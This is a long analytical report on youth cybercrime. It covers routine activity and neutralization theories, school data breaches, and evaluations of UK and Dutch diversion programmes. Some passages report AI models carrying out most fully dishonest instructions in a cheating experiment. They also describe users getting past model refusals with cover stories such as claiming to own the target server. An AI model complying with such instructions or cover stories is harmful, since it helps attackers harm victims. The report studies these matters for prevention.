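| Suitable target | An account with a weak or visible password | A system with a flaw the pupil can exploit | A system with a flaw the agent can exploit |
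| Absent guardian | Nobody watches the desk or checks logins | Nobody monitors the network | Nobody monitors the network, and the AI provider doesn't stop the attempt |
| Place | Usually starts in school | Anywhere with a connection | Anywhere with a connection |

AI changes almost nothing for the pupil with the teacher's password, who already had the ability to get in. It makes a difference when there is no password to steal. In one of the ICO's cases, three Year 11 students, aged 15 or 16, used tools from the internet to break passwords and security protocols and got into a system holding personal information on more than 1,400 students. They said they were interested in IT and wanted to test their skills, and two of them belonged to a hacking forum. With an AI agent, a pupil who had no interest in IT and had never visited such a forum might manage the same thing.

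Suppose AI multiplied the 11 sophisticated incidents in the ICO's data by sixteen, the factor in the invented example at the start, while the number of other incidents stayed the same. There would then be 176 sophisticated incidents, and the total would rise from 215 to 380. That 77% increase would be serious, but far less than sixteenfold, because the crimes that needed no skill would not increase.

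Yar's objection also doesn't apply to the password cases, because the pupil, the scrap of paper and the distracted teacher may all be in the same room. If an agent can find its own way into a school's systems, a pupil who sits near the teacher's desk has less of an advantage over a former pupil or a stranger in another country. Some of the growth in attacks on schools might therefore never appear in figures about insiders.

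AI could also weaken existing protections. If the school required a code from the teacher's phone as well as a password, it would probably prevent many of the stolen-login cases. Most pupils would have given up at that obstacle without AI, but they can now ask an agent for another way in.

The ICO's figures include only breaches that schools noticed and reported. Skilled intruders are harder to notice than a pupil who logs in as a teacher, so sophisticated attacks may make up more than 5% of the true total. The figures also end before agents became widely available, so they are a good baseline. If the ICO repeated the analysis for 2026 and 2027, a rise in sophisticated attacks by pupils with no fall in stolen logins would suggest that AI had brought in new attackers. If sophisticated attacks replaced stolen logins one for one, the same pupils had probably changed their methods.

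### Who could be the guardian?

Later versions of the theory divide crime prevention among several people. In the version DocMcKee's *Crime Science* describes, guardians protect the target, handlers know the offender well enough to influence them, and managers are responsible for the place. After three decades of varying interpretations, Hollis, Felson and Welsh (2013) argue in *The capable guardian in routine activities theory* for a definition of guardianship consistent with the original. A strict definition matters because if anything that reduces crime counts as a guardian, the claim that guardians reduce crime is true by definition.

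Parents are handlers, and the ICO urges them to talk regularly with their children about what they do online, which fits the nine-country survey's finding about parents' approval. But AI gives parents less time to notice, because a child who once needed months to learn hacking might have left signs of it around the house, while an evening with a coding agent may look like homework.

A school can play all three roles, since its teachers know the pupils and its staff run both the building and many of the systems. The ICO found that poor data protection practices caused 23% of the incidents, including staff leaving devices unattended and letting students use them. Wrongly configured systems or access rights caused another 17%. Fixing these basic problems helps against pupils whether or not they use an AI agent.

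The owners and suppliers of records systems can limit the damage after somebody gets in. At one college, a student with a staff login viewed, changed or deleted personal information belonging to more than 9,000 people, including health data and safeguarding logs. Few employees need that much access. A system that limited what each account could reach, or flagged unusual changes, could have reduced the harm whether the student had stolen the password or used an AI agent.

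AI providers are harder to place. They don't own the school's records and usually know little about the pupil. They come closest to being managers, if a conversation with a model counts as a cyber place. A provider sees a request before the attack starts, whereas the school sees only what reaches its network. But the provider may be unable to tell a pupil from the school's technician, who could have a good reason to type the same request.

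In Ekblom and Tilley's terms, a model that refuses to help withholds a resource from the offender but adds no protection to the school, whereas a well-protected records system resists an attack whichever tool the pupil uses. After a refusal, the pupil can still run an open-weight model that no provider monitors, or get a finished program from a friend, as the second Kaikatsu suspect allegedly did. Refusals should therefore work best on pupils who won't bother to look for an alternative, and there may be a lot of them.

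### Why do most people with the chance do nothing?

Cohen and Felson took criminal inclination as given. Yar reads routine activity theorists as supposing that everybody has plenty of motives for breaking the law. This simplification was reasonable for explaining why burglary rose, because motives only had to stay roughly the same while other things changed. It is much less useful for explaining why so few people commit a crime that almost anyone around them could commit.

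The ICO's reports include about 63 incidents over 32 months in which students used stolen logins, or about two a month in a country with millions of pupils and presumably many poorly protected passwords. The true number must be far higher, since the ICO also states that around 5% of 14-year-olds admit to hacking. Even so, 95% don't admit to it, although most of them spend their days around computers and busy adults.

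It is more plausible that many pupils had a real opportunity and didn't take it than that some guardian was present whenever a pupil left a password alone. A defender of the theory could argue that there must have been a guardian each time, but if the only evidence for this is that no crime happened, Sutton's complaint applies in full.

Pupils who leave a password alone may have different reasons, which the three elements of routine activity theory don't separate. One who fears getting caught might change their mind if an agent offered to cover their tracks, while one who thinks using the password would be wrong would first need an excuse.

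## How do young attackers excuse what they do, and does AI make it easier?

Neutralization theory tries to explain offenders who break rules they believe in, such as a pupil who uses a teacher's password despite thinking it wrong. Sykes and Matza (1957) argued in *Techniques of Neutralization* that most young delinquents accept society's rules and rely on excuses to break them. They were replying to sociologists who thought delinquents belonged to a subculture that reversed society's values and considered crime right.

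Sykes and Matza had four reasons for doubting that delinquents think stealing is right. Many delinquents feel guilty or ashamed, whereas someone who thought stealing was right would feel indignant when caught. They often admire honest people. They also treat some people, such as friends, as off limits, which would be odd if they approved of theft. Finally, they depend on adults, and even parents who break the law usually tell their children not to. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence about guilt came from the impressions of people who worked with young offenders.

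Sykes and Matza argued that delinquents take the exceptions that ordinary rules already have and extend them further than the law does. Most people think killing is wrong but make an exception for soldiers in battle, and criminal law accepts defences such as necessity and self-defence. A neutralization technique is an excuse that lets a person break a rule they otherwise accept. Sykes and Matza's boldest claim was that people often have the excuse ready before the act, and that it makes the act possible.

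In the entry model, an excuse reduces *M*, the moral discomfort of an attack. Suppose a teenager expects a benefit of 10 from an attack, a punishment of 2 and a moral discomfort of 8. If the attack also takes an effort of 12, the drawbacks add up to 22. An excuse that halves the discomfort reduces them only to 18, so the teenager still doesn't attack. If AI reduces the effort to 1, the drawbacks are 11 without the excuse and 7 with it, so the teenager attacks only with the excuse. Excuses should therefore matter more as hacking gets easier, even if AI doesn't make them more convincing.

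### Five excuses, and how hackers use them

Most of the examples come from two studies. For *Hacking and Fraud*, Hutchings interviewed seven offenders and 15 Australian police officers and read documents from 54 court cases. For their study of booter operators, Hutchings and Clayton managed to contact 51 websites in 2014 and got 13 responses.

Denial of injury is the claim that nobody really got hurt. In an earlier Israeli study that Hutchings and Clayton summarise, hackers said that downloading information was copying, not stealing. Fraudsters tell the Australian police that the bank will refund the victim.

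Denial of the victim is the claim that the victim deserved the harm. A former hacker told Hutchings that anyone too stupid to secure their information shouldn't be looking after it. Sykes and Matza also used the term for victims who are absent, unknown or abstract, which describes most victims of hacking. One of the ten men interviewed for *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* had thought of the people he blackmailed as "an object that I wanted money from", but said he couldn't even have stolen from a shop.

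Condemning the condemners means shifting attention to the faults of the people who disapprove. One booter operator thought governments should ban pornography before booters. A man who broke into American military computers left a note comparing US foreign policy to terrorism.

Offenders who appeal to higher loyalties put some other obligation above the law. Sykes and Matza were thinking of loyalty to friends or a gang, but hackers more often cite a public benefit, such as free information or better security. Eight of the 13 booter operators said they ran their services so that people could test their own networks. One operator admitted that the money came from people who wanted to keep targets offline and from "kids who want to feel like they are hackers".

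Denial of responsibility, the claim that something outside the offender's control caused the act, is rare among hackers. Hutchings found little of it. *Between hackers and white-collar offenders* (2010), which draws on interviews with 54 Israeli hackers, found none and reports this as one way they differ from white-collar criminals. The likely reason is pride, since someone who has spent months learning to break into a system wants the credit for it.

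Booter operators are an exception because they sell attacks on targets their customers choose. They can therefore blame the customer, and several did. One added that hosting companies should protect their own clients and that his lawyer had approved his terms and conditions. Hutchings and Clayton also describe a study of court records which found that defendants often denied responsibility, blaming computer addiction or a virus. But defendants have an obvious motive to make such claims, and the courts acquitted two who blamed a virus, so those two may have been telling the truth.

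Some hackers also refuse to target certain victims, as Sykes and Matza would expect. One man who hacked and committed fraud said he wouldn't steal from someone recently bereaved, and a police officer had met hackers who refused to attack hospitals. This suggests they see something wrong with hacking, since otherwise they would have no reason to spare anyone.

### Hackers who feel no shame

Some hackers don't seem to feel guilty at all, which is awkward for the theory. Turgeman-Goldschmidt (2008), in *Meanings that Hackers Assign to their Being a Hacker*, interviewed 54 Israelis who called themselves hackers, in 1998 and 1999. They felt no shame, and the ex-hackers among them expressed no guilt about what they had done. They saw themselves as technological wizards who broke boundaries. Excuses protect people from guilt, so it is unclear why these hackers would need them.

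The excuses may have worked so well that no guilt was left, or the hackers may never have thought hacking was wrong. An interview years later can't separate these explanations. The second is quite plausible for Israel at that time. When a young Israeli known as the Analyzer broke into Pentagon computers, the prime minister called him superb and another minister said he shouldn't stand trial. A 16-year-old who attacked neo-Nazi and Hamas websites became a celebrity at school. Neither faced much disapproval, so they had little need for excuses. The sample also included people who had mainly copied software, which few people feel guilty about.

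Some hackers may not consider whether an attack is right or wrong. *Hackers' accounts* (2005) describes hacking as a new form of social entertainment, and several of the men in *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* compared it to solving a puzzle or playing a game. If a teenager sees attacking a company's server as a game, they don't feel a need to justify it, and the theory explains little about why they did it.

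### Does the excuse come before the crime?

Surveys support a link between excuses and hacking. Morris tested this link in *Computer Hacking and the Techniques of Neutralization* (2012). *Neutralizing Cyber Attacks* (2021) asked college students how willing they would be to deface websites and break into financial and government servers, at home and abroad. Students who accepted more excuses were more willing to carry out every kind of attack, even after the analysis controlled for computer skills, friends' behaviour, time spent online and sex. The link was strongest for condemning the condemners and for claiming to be entitled to do it, an excuse added to the list later.

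The study controlled for skill, so its result means that excuses distinguished willing students from unwilling ones who were equally good with computers. That distinction matters most if AI makes everyone able to attack. But students risk nothing by saying they are willing on a questionnaire, and a statistically significant link can still be too weak to predict who will attack.

A more basic problem is that a link between excuses and attacks doesn't show which came first. A student who broke into a server last year may have adopted the excuse afterwards. Asking about future attacks helps a little, since people can't be excusing an attack they haven't committed, but they may be excusing an earlier one. The excuse and the willingness to attack may also both come from the same attitude. Someone who thinks hacking a bank is no big deal will probably agree that banks deserve it and say they would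 do it.

Interviews are even worse at showing whether the excuse or the attack came first, because hackers describe their reasons to a stranger long after the event. Hutchings and Clayton suspected that the operators who took part may have done so partly to justify themselves. Recent research on teenagers doesn't help much either, since excuses were not among the six themes Savka found in her review.

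The two views may be compatible, because an excuse invented after the first attack is already available before the second. *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* fits this account. It uses neutralization to explain why people continue hacking, and other theories, such as low self-control, to explain why they start. One interviewee found security holes and tried to report them, but the owners largely ignored him. He then began selling what he had found. His grievance could well explain why he went on to profit from the holes, but it can hardly explain why he first went looking for them.

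To properly test whether the excuses come before the hacking, researchers would have to record the excuses of teenagers who have never hacked and see who later does. They could also run an experiment that gives an excuse to some people and not to others.

### Cheating through a machine

Nils Köbis and colleagues ran 13 studies close to this second kind, with more than 8,000 participants, and published them in *Nature* in September 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* explains that participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some people reported the number themselves. Others had a machine report it, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct the machine.

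| How people reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Trained the machine on data from an honest, partly honest or dishonest player | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Dishonesty rose even when participants had no choice about delegating. The result therefore can't just mean that dishonest people prefer to use machines.

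The difference between the first two rows best isolates the effect of delegation. Telling a machine to report a two as a six is as clearly a lie as reporting a six yourself, yet honesty fell by about 20 percentage points. Letting people set a vague goal lowered honesty by roughly another 60 points, so vagueness seems to have mattered about three times as much as delegation. Some of that further drop probably came from people who didn't intend to be dishonest, because a scale with "maximize profit" at one end suggests that profit is an acceptable goal.

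In later studies, participants wrote instructions in plain language, either to an AI model or to another person. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". However, the researchers found only some evidence that people had worse intentions when instructing an AI than when instructing a person. Much of the excuse may come from delegating the act, whether to an AI or a person, so a teenager who talks a friend into an attack could excuse it the same way.

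The AI models went along with cheating far more often than the human helpers did. People carried out 42% of fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a game about evading tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. A friend with scruples may refuse to cheat on someone's behalf, but these models mostly complied. They are now old, though, and newer models refuse most prohibited requests about hacking, so the 93% is a poor guide to whether a model today would help a teenager with a break-in.

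Laboratory cheating also differs from hacking, so we should be cautious about applying these results to attackers. Misreporting a die roll doesn't lead to prison, and it costs only the research budget a small sum. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development notes that behaviour in this task reflects real dishonesty such as fare dodging and unethical sales tactics. A pupil who looks around a teacher's account may be similar to a fare dodger, but somebody who extorts money from a hospital is not. Users also find it harder to stay vague about a break-in, because they usually have to name a target and the agent reports what it is doing.

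The experiments are therefore decent evidence that delegation makes people more willing, before they act, to do slightly wrong things. That supports Sykes and Matza's claim that excuses come before the act. The percentages don't apply to hacking, and the effect is probably much smaller for something people know is a serious crime.

### "The model did it"

AI could give hackers a way to deny responsibility for their attacks, the one excuse they have rarely used. A hacker who wrote the attack can't easily deny responsibility and usually doesn't want to, because they are proud of the work. Someone who typed two sentences into a coding agent has less reason to be proud and can more easily blame the agent.

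Blaming the AI should appeal least to people who attack for status, because they can't claim credit for an attack and deny responsibility for it to the same audience. They could still boast to their friends and blame the AI to their parents. The excuse should be more useful to people who act on a grudge or want money, and don't care who gets the credit.

A milder excuse is "I only asked." Booter customers could already tell themselves that they had only paid, while the operators blamed the customers. British, American and Australian law covers both customers and operators. When someone uses an AI agent, they are the only person involved in the attack, which ought to weaken the excuse. But the die-roll experiments suggest that people can shift responsibility well enough to a machine.

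Guardrails may strengthen one of the new excuses, "It agreed to help." People know that AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a teenager whose request goes through may conclude that it can't have been very harmful. Guardrails that stop most attacks could therefore make people more comfortable with the ones they miss. But users also learn from a refusal that the request is wrong, and at least some of them stop there, so this isn't a reason to remove guardrails.

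Getting past a guardrail may also involve rehearsing an excuse. A user who tells the model that the target is their own server, or that they are practising for a course, gives much the same justification as the booter operators did. The user may come to half believe it, or having to invent a cover story may remind them that they are doing something they need to hide. An experiment could test this by asking some participants to justify a borderline request before a model answers it, then comparing how wrong they and the other participants think the request was.

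AI may strengthen the older excuses too. One man in *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* felt that he had never really targeted anyone because he sent spam in bulk. Someone who breaks into websites could use the same excuse if an AI agent works through a list of sites and picks the weak ones. If the agent also sorts the stolen files, the attacker may never see a victim's name.

AI could also make attacks harder to excuse. Sykes and Matza thought that young people learn their excuses from others, and young hackers have long picked them up on forums along with technical skills. Hutchings and Clayton make the same point about the communities where booter operators learned their trade. A teenager who goes from idea to attack in one afternoon with an AI agent hasn't spent months hearing that careless companies deserve what they get. They might feel worse about the attack than an experienced hacker would,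 and be easier to talk out of the next one. But many of these excuses, such as the idea that a big company can afford the loss, are also common outside forums.

No published interviews or surveys from 2025 or 2026 show young attackers excusing themselves by blaming an AI. The interviews for *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* ended in March 2024, before agents could carry out a whole attack. The Japanese suspects' statements to police point slightly the other way, since the boy accused of the Bandai attack said, perhaps out of pride, that he had written the code himself and only used ChatGPT to improve it. Novices who use agents are the most likely to blame the model, but researchers have not yet interviewed them.

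### Answering an excuse in advance

If an excuse makes an attack possible, a message that rebuts it beforehand might prevent the attack. *Neutralizing Cyber Attacks* links its results to situational crime prevention, which includes removing offenders' excuses. The message has to address the excuse the person would actually use. A warning about prison may frighten someone who believes that nobody gets hurt, but it doesn't address that belief. The messages in this table are untested illustrations.

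| Excuse | How it might sound with AI | A message that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "The model did it" | You chose the target, and the law treats the attack as yours |
| Denial of injury | "It only copied some files" | Somebody has to tell each of these people that a stranger has their medical records |
| Denial of the victim | "It picked the sites with bad security" | The people in those files didn't choose the security |
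| Condemning the condemners | "AI companies take everyone's data anyway" | The people whose data you would take are not AI companies |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I was showing them their weak spots" | Here is how to report a weakness legally |

Choosing when to challenge a young attacker's excuses is harder than choosing the words. AI leaves parents and teachers so little time to notice an interest in hacking that the only chance to step in may be during the conversation with the model, just before the attack. A refusal could include one sentence about the victim or about who is responsible, which would take the provider almost no effort. People who use open-weight models would be much harder to reach, since anyone can change how those models respond.

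If young attackers mostly start making excuses after their first attack, there will be few excuses for a message to counter before then. The message would work better immediately after a minor offence, before the excuse becomes a habit. For hackers who see it all as a game, the message would first have to show them that there is a victim, perhaps by describing what a past attack did to one person.

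Messages can also backfire when the excuse is partly true. Telling teenagers that there are proper ways to report a security hole won't persuade those whose earlier reports went unanswered. A prompt reply from one of the companies might have done more than any warning to keep the man who reported holes from later selling them.

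## Do the UK's diversion programmes keep young people out of cybercrime?

Cyber Choices, the UK's national diversion programme for cybercrime, aims to reach young people before they offend or soon after a minor offence. It steers them away from prosecution, or from crime altogether, and towards support or education. The National Crime Agency coordinates the programme, and regional and local police cyber teams deliver it. It covers only cyber-dependent crime, so a teenager who runs scam adverts would not qualify.

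In January 2026 the agency published its first evaluation of the whole programme. Of 1,041 people referred, six later committed a proven offence under the Computer Misuse Act. That is very few, but the evaluation had no comparison group and mostly covered the years before AI agents became common.

### From referral to discharge

Derbyshire County Council's *Derby and Derbyshire Cyber Choices Toolkit* (2023) explains the referral process to teachers, social workers and other professionals. Anyone, including a parent, can refer someone. The person referred should either have "a high technical ability in computing" and be vulnerable to exploitation, or be close to committing cybercrime.

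The referrer first talks to the young person and their parents, then fills in a form about the young person's computer skills and possible intentions. The regional police unit checks whether the police already know the young person, makes an initial risk assessment and assigns an officer. After getting the parents' written consent, the officer meets the young person, often at school and with another adult present. They talk about the young person's equipment, skills, motives, online friends and knowledge of the law, and agree a plan.

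The rest depends on the person. The officer usually teaches them about the Computer Misuse Act, the harm attacks do to victims, and careers in computing. Some young people also get a place at a coding club, online training or legal hacking challenges. The Metropolitan Police's *Cyber Choices* guidance explains that the programme helps people develop their interest in computing legally rather than diverting them from it. The officer reviews the risk throughout and makes a final assessment before discharge. Taking part is voluntary, although police can use the programme to settle a Computer Misuse Act offence without a prosecution.

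One of the toolkit's case studies is about a seven-year-old autistic boy who was obsessed with the game Roblox. An online friend stole game money that the boy had paid for with real money. The boy then learned from YouTube how to guess passwords, tricked other friends into giving him information and took money from their accounts. His school noticed and referred him. An officer taught his mother how to keep him safer online, met him at school and gave him some simple activities to help him pursue his interest legally.

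### What the agency counted

The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) draws on the 1,077 referrals that the national team received between December 2017 and April 2025. In September 2025, analysts looked up each person on the Police National Computer, which holds records of proven offences. They left out 36 people with no date of birth on file because they couldn't be sure of finding the right record.

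| Group (age at referral) | People | Later proven offence | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Computer Misuse Act offences only | 1,041 | 6 | 0.58% | 0.3–1.3% |
| Everyone, any offence | 1,041 | 144 | 13.83% | 11.9–16.1% |
| Under 14, any offence | 262 | 26 | 9.9% | 6.9–14.1% |
| 14–15, any offence | 371 | 72 | 19.4% | 15.7–23.7% |
| 16–17, any offence | 209 | 29 | 13.9% | 9.8–19.2% |
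| 18–24, any offence | 143 | 17 | 11.9% | 7.6–18.2% |
| 25 and over, any offence | 56 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0–6.4% |

The rate was 15.08% for all under-18s and 8.54% for adults. The agency points out that this difference follows the usual pattern of offending by age, so it doesn't show that the programme works better for adults.

At least 138 of the 144 people who offended later had no proven cyber-dependent offence among their new crimes. The all-crime figure therefore mostly measures ordinary offending, and the earlier offences that best predicted later offending were also ordinary.

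| Earlier offence | People with it | Offended later, with it | Offended later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common assault | 28 | 57.1% | 12.6% |
| Criminal damage | 27 | 55.6% | 12.7% |
| Battery | 26 | 50.0% | 12.9% |
| Assault causing actual bodily harm | 17 | 47.1% | 13.3% |
| False representation for gain (a type of fraud) | 15 | 40.0% | 13.4% |

These groups are small, and some people may be in several of them. The agency also picked these five offences because they had the highest reoffending rates, which exaggerates how well the offences would predict future reoffending, but the gaps are still too large to dismiss.

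### Is half the benchmark a good result?

The agency's main finding is that participants committed new cyber-dependent offences at about half the benchmark rate, 0.58% against 1.14%. The benchmark comes from *Cyber offending predictors and pathways in middle adolescence* (Maras, Sweiry and colleagues, 2024). It is the share of children in a long-running British survey who reported persistent cyber offending between the ages of 14 and 17.

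Too few participants offended to establish a difference from the benchmark. At the benchmark rate of 1.14%, about 12 of the 1,041 participants would have offended, and only six did. The confidence interval around the observed rate of 0.58% extends to 1.3%, so it includes the benchmark. If the true rate were 1.14%, chance would still produce six or fewer offenders about one time in twenty.

The bigger problem is that the two percentages measure different things, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. In the survey, teenagers reported what they had done, whereas the evaluation counted only offences that the police had detected and proved. As a hypothetical example, if the police proved an offence against one in twenty people who hack, six proven offenders would mean about 120 actual ones, or 11.5% of participants.

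The National Crime Agency acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, but calls the benchmark "deliberately conservative" because it comes from the general population. The agency is right that young people already in trouble for hacking should be harder to keep below 1.14% than ordinary teenagers. But counting only proven offences makes the programme look better, and nobody knows which of the two effects is larger. The agency therefore has no good basis for saying that the true rate of desistance (the share who stop offending) is probably higher than the figures suggest.

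A fairer benchmark would be the share of young hackers who carry on without intervention. If 1.14% of all teenagers persist, that is roughly 23% of the 5% who admitted hacking or trying to at 14 in a survey reported by SiliconANGLE (2018). This estimate is crude because the surveys may define hacking differently and some people start later. But it shows how much the benchmark depends on whether it includes teenagers who never hacked.

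### Can someone reoffend without a first offence?

For crime of any kind, the agency compares its figure of 13.83% with national reoffending rates of 32.9% for juveniles and 25.8% for adults. It uses the simple average of those two rates, 29.35%, which understates the difference because four-fifths of the participants were juveniles. Weighting the rates by age gives 31.5%.

National reoffending rates, however, cover people who have just received a conviction or caution, or left prison. Cyber Choices also accepts people who are merely at risk. The evaluation counts a participant's later conviction for shoplifting as reoffending, even if it is their first proven offence. Children like the seven-year-old can't have a proven offence until they turn ten, the age of criminal responsibility in England and Wales.

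This could explain the whole gap. Suppose 300 participants had a criminal record and 32% of them reoffended, close to the national rate. That makes 96 people. If 6.5% of the other 741 committed a first proven offence, that adds 48. The total would be 144, the number the agency found, even if the programme had no effect. The 300 and the 6.5% are invented, but the agency could replace them with real figures from records it already has.

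The table of earlier offences hints at what those figures might show. Participants with a record of assault, criminal damage or fraud reoffended at rates of 40% to 57%, well above both national averages. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the programme, since these are its worst-performing groups and many participants had far longer than a year to reoffend. But the participants who most resemble people in the national statistics don't seem to have done unusually well.

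Follow-up varied from about five months to nearly eight years, while the national rates cover one year. The agency argues that this makes its comparison cautious, because people followed for longer have more time to get caught. That is probably right for ordinary crime if most referrals were not recent, but the agency doesn't say how many people were referred each year. The argument is weaker for hacking because investigations are slow. The Ministry of Justice waits six months after its follow-up year for cases to finish, but the agency did not. If the police worked at the pace of the Japanese investigations described earlier, they would still have been investigating many offences from late 2024 when the analysts checked the records.

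The agency says its analysis is descriptive and can't show cause and effect. It plans a version with a fixed one-year follow-up, which would solve the timing problem but still lack a comparison group. Evaluations of other British programmes have included one. Justice Data Lab's *Reoffending behaviour after support from HMPPS CFO Activity Hubs* (2026) found that about 26 of every 100 men who used a support service reoffended within a year, against about 24 of every 100 in a comparison group. Cyber Choices might do much better, but finding out would require a similar test.

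### What participants report

Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023) provide the best independent evidence on the British approach in *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*. They surveyed people who had received a police visit, a warning letter or a place at a workshop between March 2018 and January 2020. The full-day workshops, held with security companies, covered the law, training and jobs. The researchers invited 182 people to take the survey, three-quarters of whom had come to police attention as customers of a booter site, but only 23 responded.

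Respondents rated how often they had done each of 14 harmful things online, from never (0) to daily (4). The average total fell from 6.9 before the police stepped in to below 1 afterwards, and nobody's score rose.

| | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a workshop | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| Visit or letter only | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Workshop participants started higher and so fell further, but the two groups ended up almost level. The study was so small that it could easily have missed a real advantage for workshops. It also can't show that the police caused the fall, because people tend to come to police attention when they are most active, and many would have become less active anyway. Six respondents gave reasons for stopping that were unrelated to the police or predated their contact. One wrote that he had stopped years earlier, and another that he was too lazy. But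 three directly credited the police, and seven more wrote about the harm, consequences or illegality of what they had done.

Six of the 20 people who answered the question (30%) had since done at least one of the 14 things listed. That rate is about fifty times the agency's 0.58%. The list includes game cheating and abusive messages, and four of the six had done something only once, so the result doesn't mean that the programme fails. But the gap does show that proven offences are a poor measure of what young people do.

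Bada and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns people to a workshop or to only a letter or visit. Such a trial could not rely on proven offences. It would need about 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the proven offending rate from 1.14%. Cyber Choices has averaged about 145 referrals a year, so recruiting both groups would take more than 50 years. If the trial used self-reports, and the better option cut the share still offending from 30% to 15%, about 120 people per group would be enough. Getting replies would be the hard part, since only one in eight people responded to this survey.

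### Does diversion work for other crimes?

Police have diverted young people from prosecution for decades. Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere (2018), in *Police-initiated diversion for youth to prevent future delinquent behavior*, pooled 19 evaluations, 13 of them randomised, for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social policy research. Diversion reduced the odds of reoffending by 23% (an odds ratio of 0.77, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.95). If 50% of prosecuted young people would reoffend, about 44% of diverted ones would.

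That is an average reduction of 13% before rounding. The National Crime Agency takes 13% off the national juvenile rate of 32.9% and gets 28.6%, although applying the odds ratio directly gives 27.4%. Juveniles in Cyber Choices had a rate of 15.08%, which is 54% below the national one. It is much more likely that they were at lower risk to begin with than that the programme caused the whole difference, which would make it about four times as effective as ordinary diversion.

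The review is good evidence for using Cyber Choices as an alternative to prosecution for a minor first offence. Nearly every study in it compared diversion with formal court processing, so it doesn't show whether a police visit helps a teenager who would otherwise have had no contact with the police. A visit could even do harm, because a child who becomes known as a hacker may start to see themselves as one, and Derbyshire tells parents that the referral will go on police systems.

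The evidence is also old and mostly American. Of the 19 studies in the College of Policing's *Police-initiated diversion for young people* (2021), 13 took place before 2000. The studies made 31 comparisons, of which 23 showed no clear effect, though none showed a rise in offending. A newer review, *Formal Approaches to Pre-Court Diversion* (Mallion, Hedges and colleagues, 2025), found 14% less offending across 35 studies, but only a small and statistically insignificant effect in the three British ones. It excluded programmes for young people who are only at risk, so it can't fill the gap either.

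Wilson and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between a simple warning and a warning followed by a referral to services. Similarly, the British survey found no advantage from workshops. Diversion may help more by keeping young people out of court, or through a serious conversation with a police officer, than through the activities that follow. If so, Cyber Choices might help people with no interest in computing more than its emphasis on technical talent suggests.

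### The Dutch version

The Netherlands has a more demanding programme, Hack_Right, for first-time offenders aged 12 to 23. According to PortSwigger's *Intervention approach mirrors tactics used in the UK*, its developers presented it as an alternative to fines, community service or suspended sentences. Participants spend time at an organisation, often a security company, where they learn about ethical hacking, complete technical assignments and reflect on their offence.

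The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* describes an evaluation of the programme's first 14 pilots, based on 28 interviews with developers, referrers, participants and the people who ran it. Those running it were generally satisfied, while participants were more critical. The content varied between participants, which makes it hard to say what a future study would be testing. The published version, *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* (Schiks, van ’t Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2024), concluded that the programme needed a stronger theoretical basis and more consistent delivery. It also described the scientific basis for linking particular risk factors to cyber offenders as still fragile.

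The evaluation did not measure reoffending. In the 2021–22 session, the lower house of the Dutch parliament asked how often people who launch denial-of-service attacks reoffend, and the government answered that it had no figures. Researchers are running a randomised trial of Halt, the Netherlands' general diversion scheme for minor offences, but the trial registration reproduced by Syfrah excludes Hack_Right participants. Dutch experience therefore shows that companies will take in young hackers, but it does not show that this prevents crime.

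### Who notices a hacker without skills?

None of this research deals with people who attack with AI. The agency's last referral came in April 2025, and its report doesn't mention AI. In the Cambridge survey, 21 of the 23 respondents rated their technical skills as proficient or advanced, and only one reported lower skills, although the most common reason for police contact was the kind of attack that anyone can launch through a booter. Skilled people may be more willing to answer a survey from a computer science department, but the survey still provides almost no evidence about less skilled people.

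Even in Derbyshire, someone with no technical ability can qualify by being on the cusp of cybercrime. The Cyber Prevent Team's *Know their digital world*, a leaflet advertising a webinar in July 2026, uses newer and broader wording. It describes the programme as for anyone at risk of committing cyber-dependent crimes, sets no age limit and doesn't mention ability. The formal criteria therefore do little to exclude people without technical skills.

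A bigger problem is that adults may not think to refer an unskilled teenager. The Derbyshire County Council toolkit lists the most reliable indicators as a high IQ, an interest in technology, social isolation and an appetite for risk. It also tells adults to look for good knowledge of coding, hacking slang and the Tor browser, which gives access to the dark web. Its other case study is a self-taught teenager who went on to hack a government agency. A sociable 15-year-old who dislikes computing and asks an AI agent to break into the school's network would show few of these signs. A few of the toolkit's other signs would still work, such as bragging about an attack or knowing things that could only have come from a teacher's email.

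Officers might also misjudge the risk a young person poses. The referral form and the first meeting both include questions about technical ability, which used to be a sensible guide to how much damage someone could do but is now a poor one for anyone with a capable AI agent. Officers could ask which AI tools the person uses, what they have asked those tools to do and whether they tried to get round a refusal. They have a good opportunity to add these questions, because a police plan for 2025–26 in the City of London Corporation's papers provides for a clearer definition of when to refer someone and a new risk assessment.

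Wider criteria would also bring in more people than the programme can now handle. If 5% of 14-year-olds hack, that is tens of thousands of people in one year group, while the programme receives about 145 referrals a year across all ages. Many of those teenagers only guess a friend's password and will stop without help. Individual visits therefore make most sense for people who have done something serious or keep repeating something minor, whatever their skill. Lessons and school assemblies can reach the others much more cheaply.

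### A coding club for someone who doesn't like coding

The main attraction of Cyber Choices is a legal outlet for talent. The National Crime Agency tells parents on its website that the average technology salary is £65,000, compared with £29,800 across the UK. This offer makes sense for someone like the Japanese teenagers who had programmed since childhood, but much less for someone who used AI because they had no interest in learning to hack.

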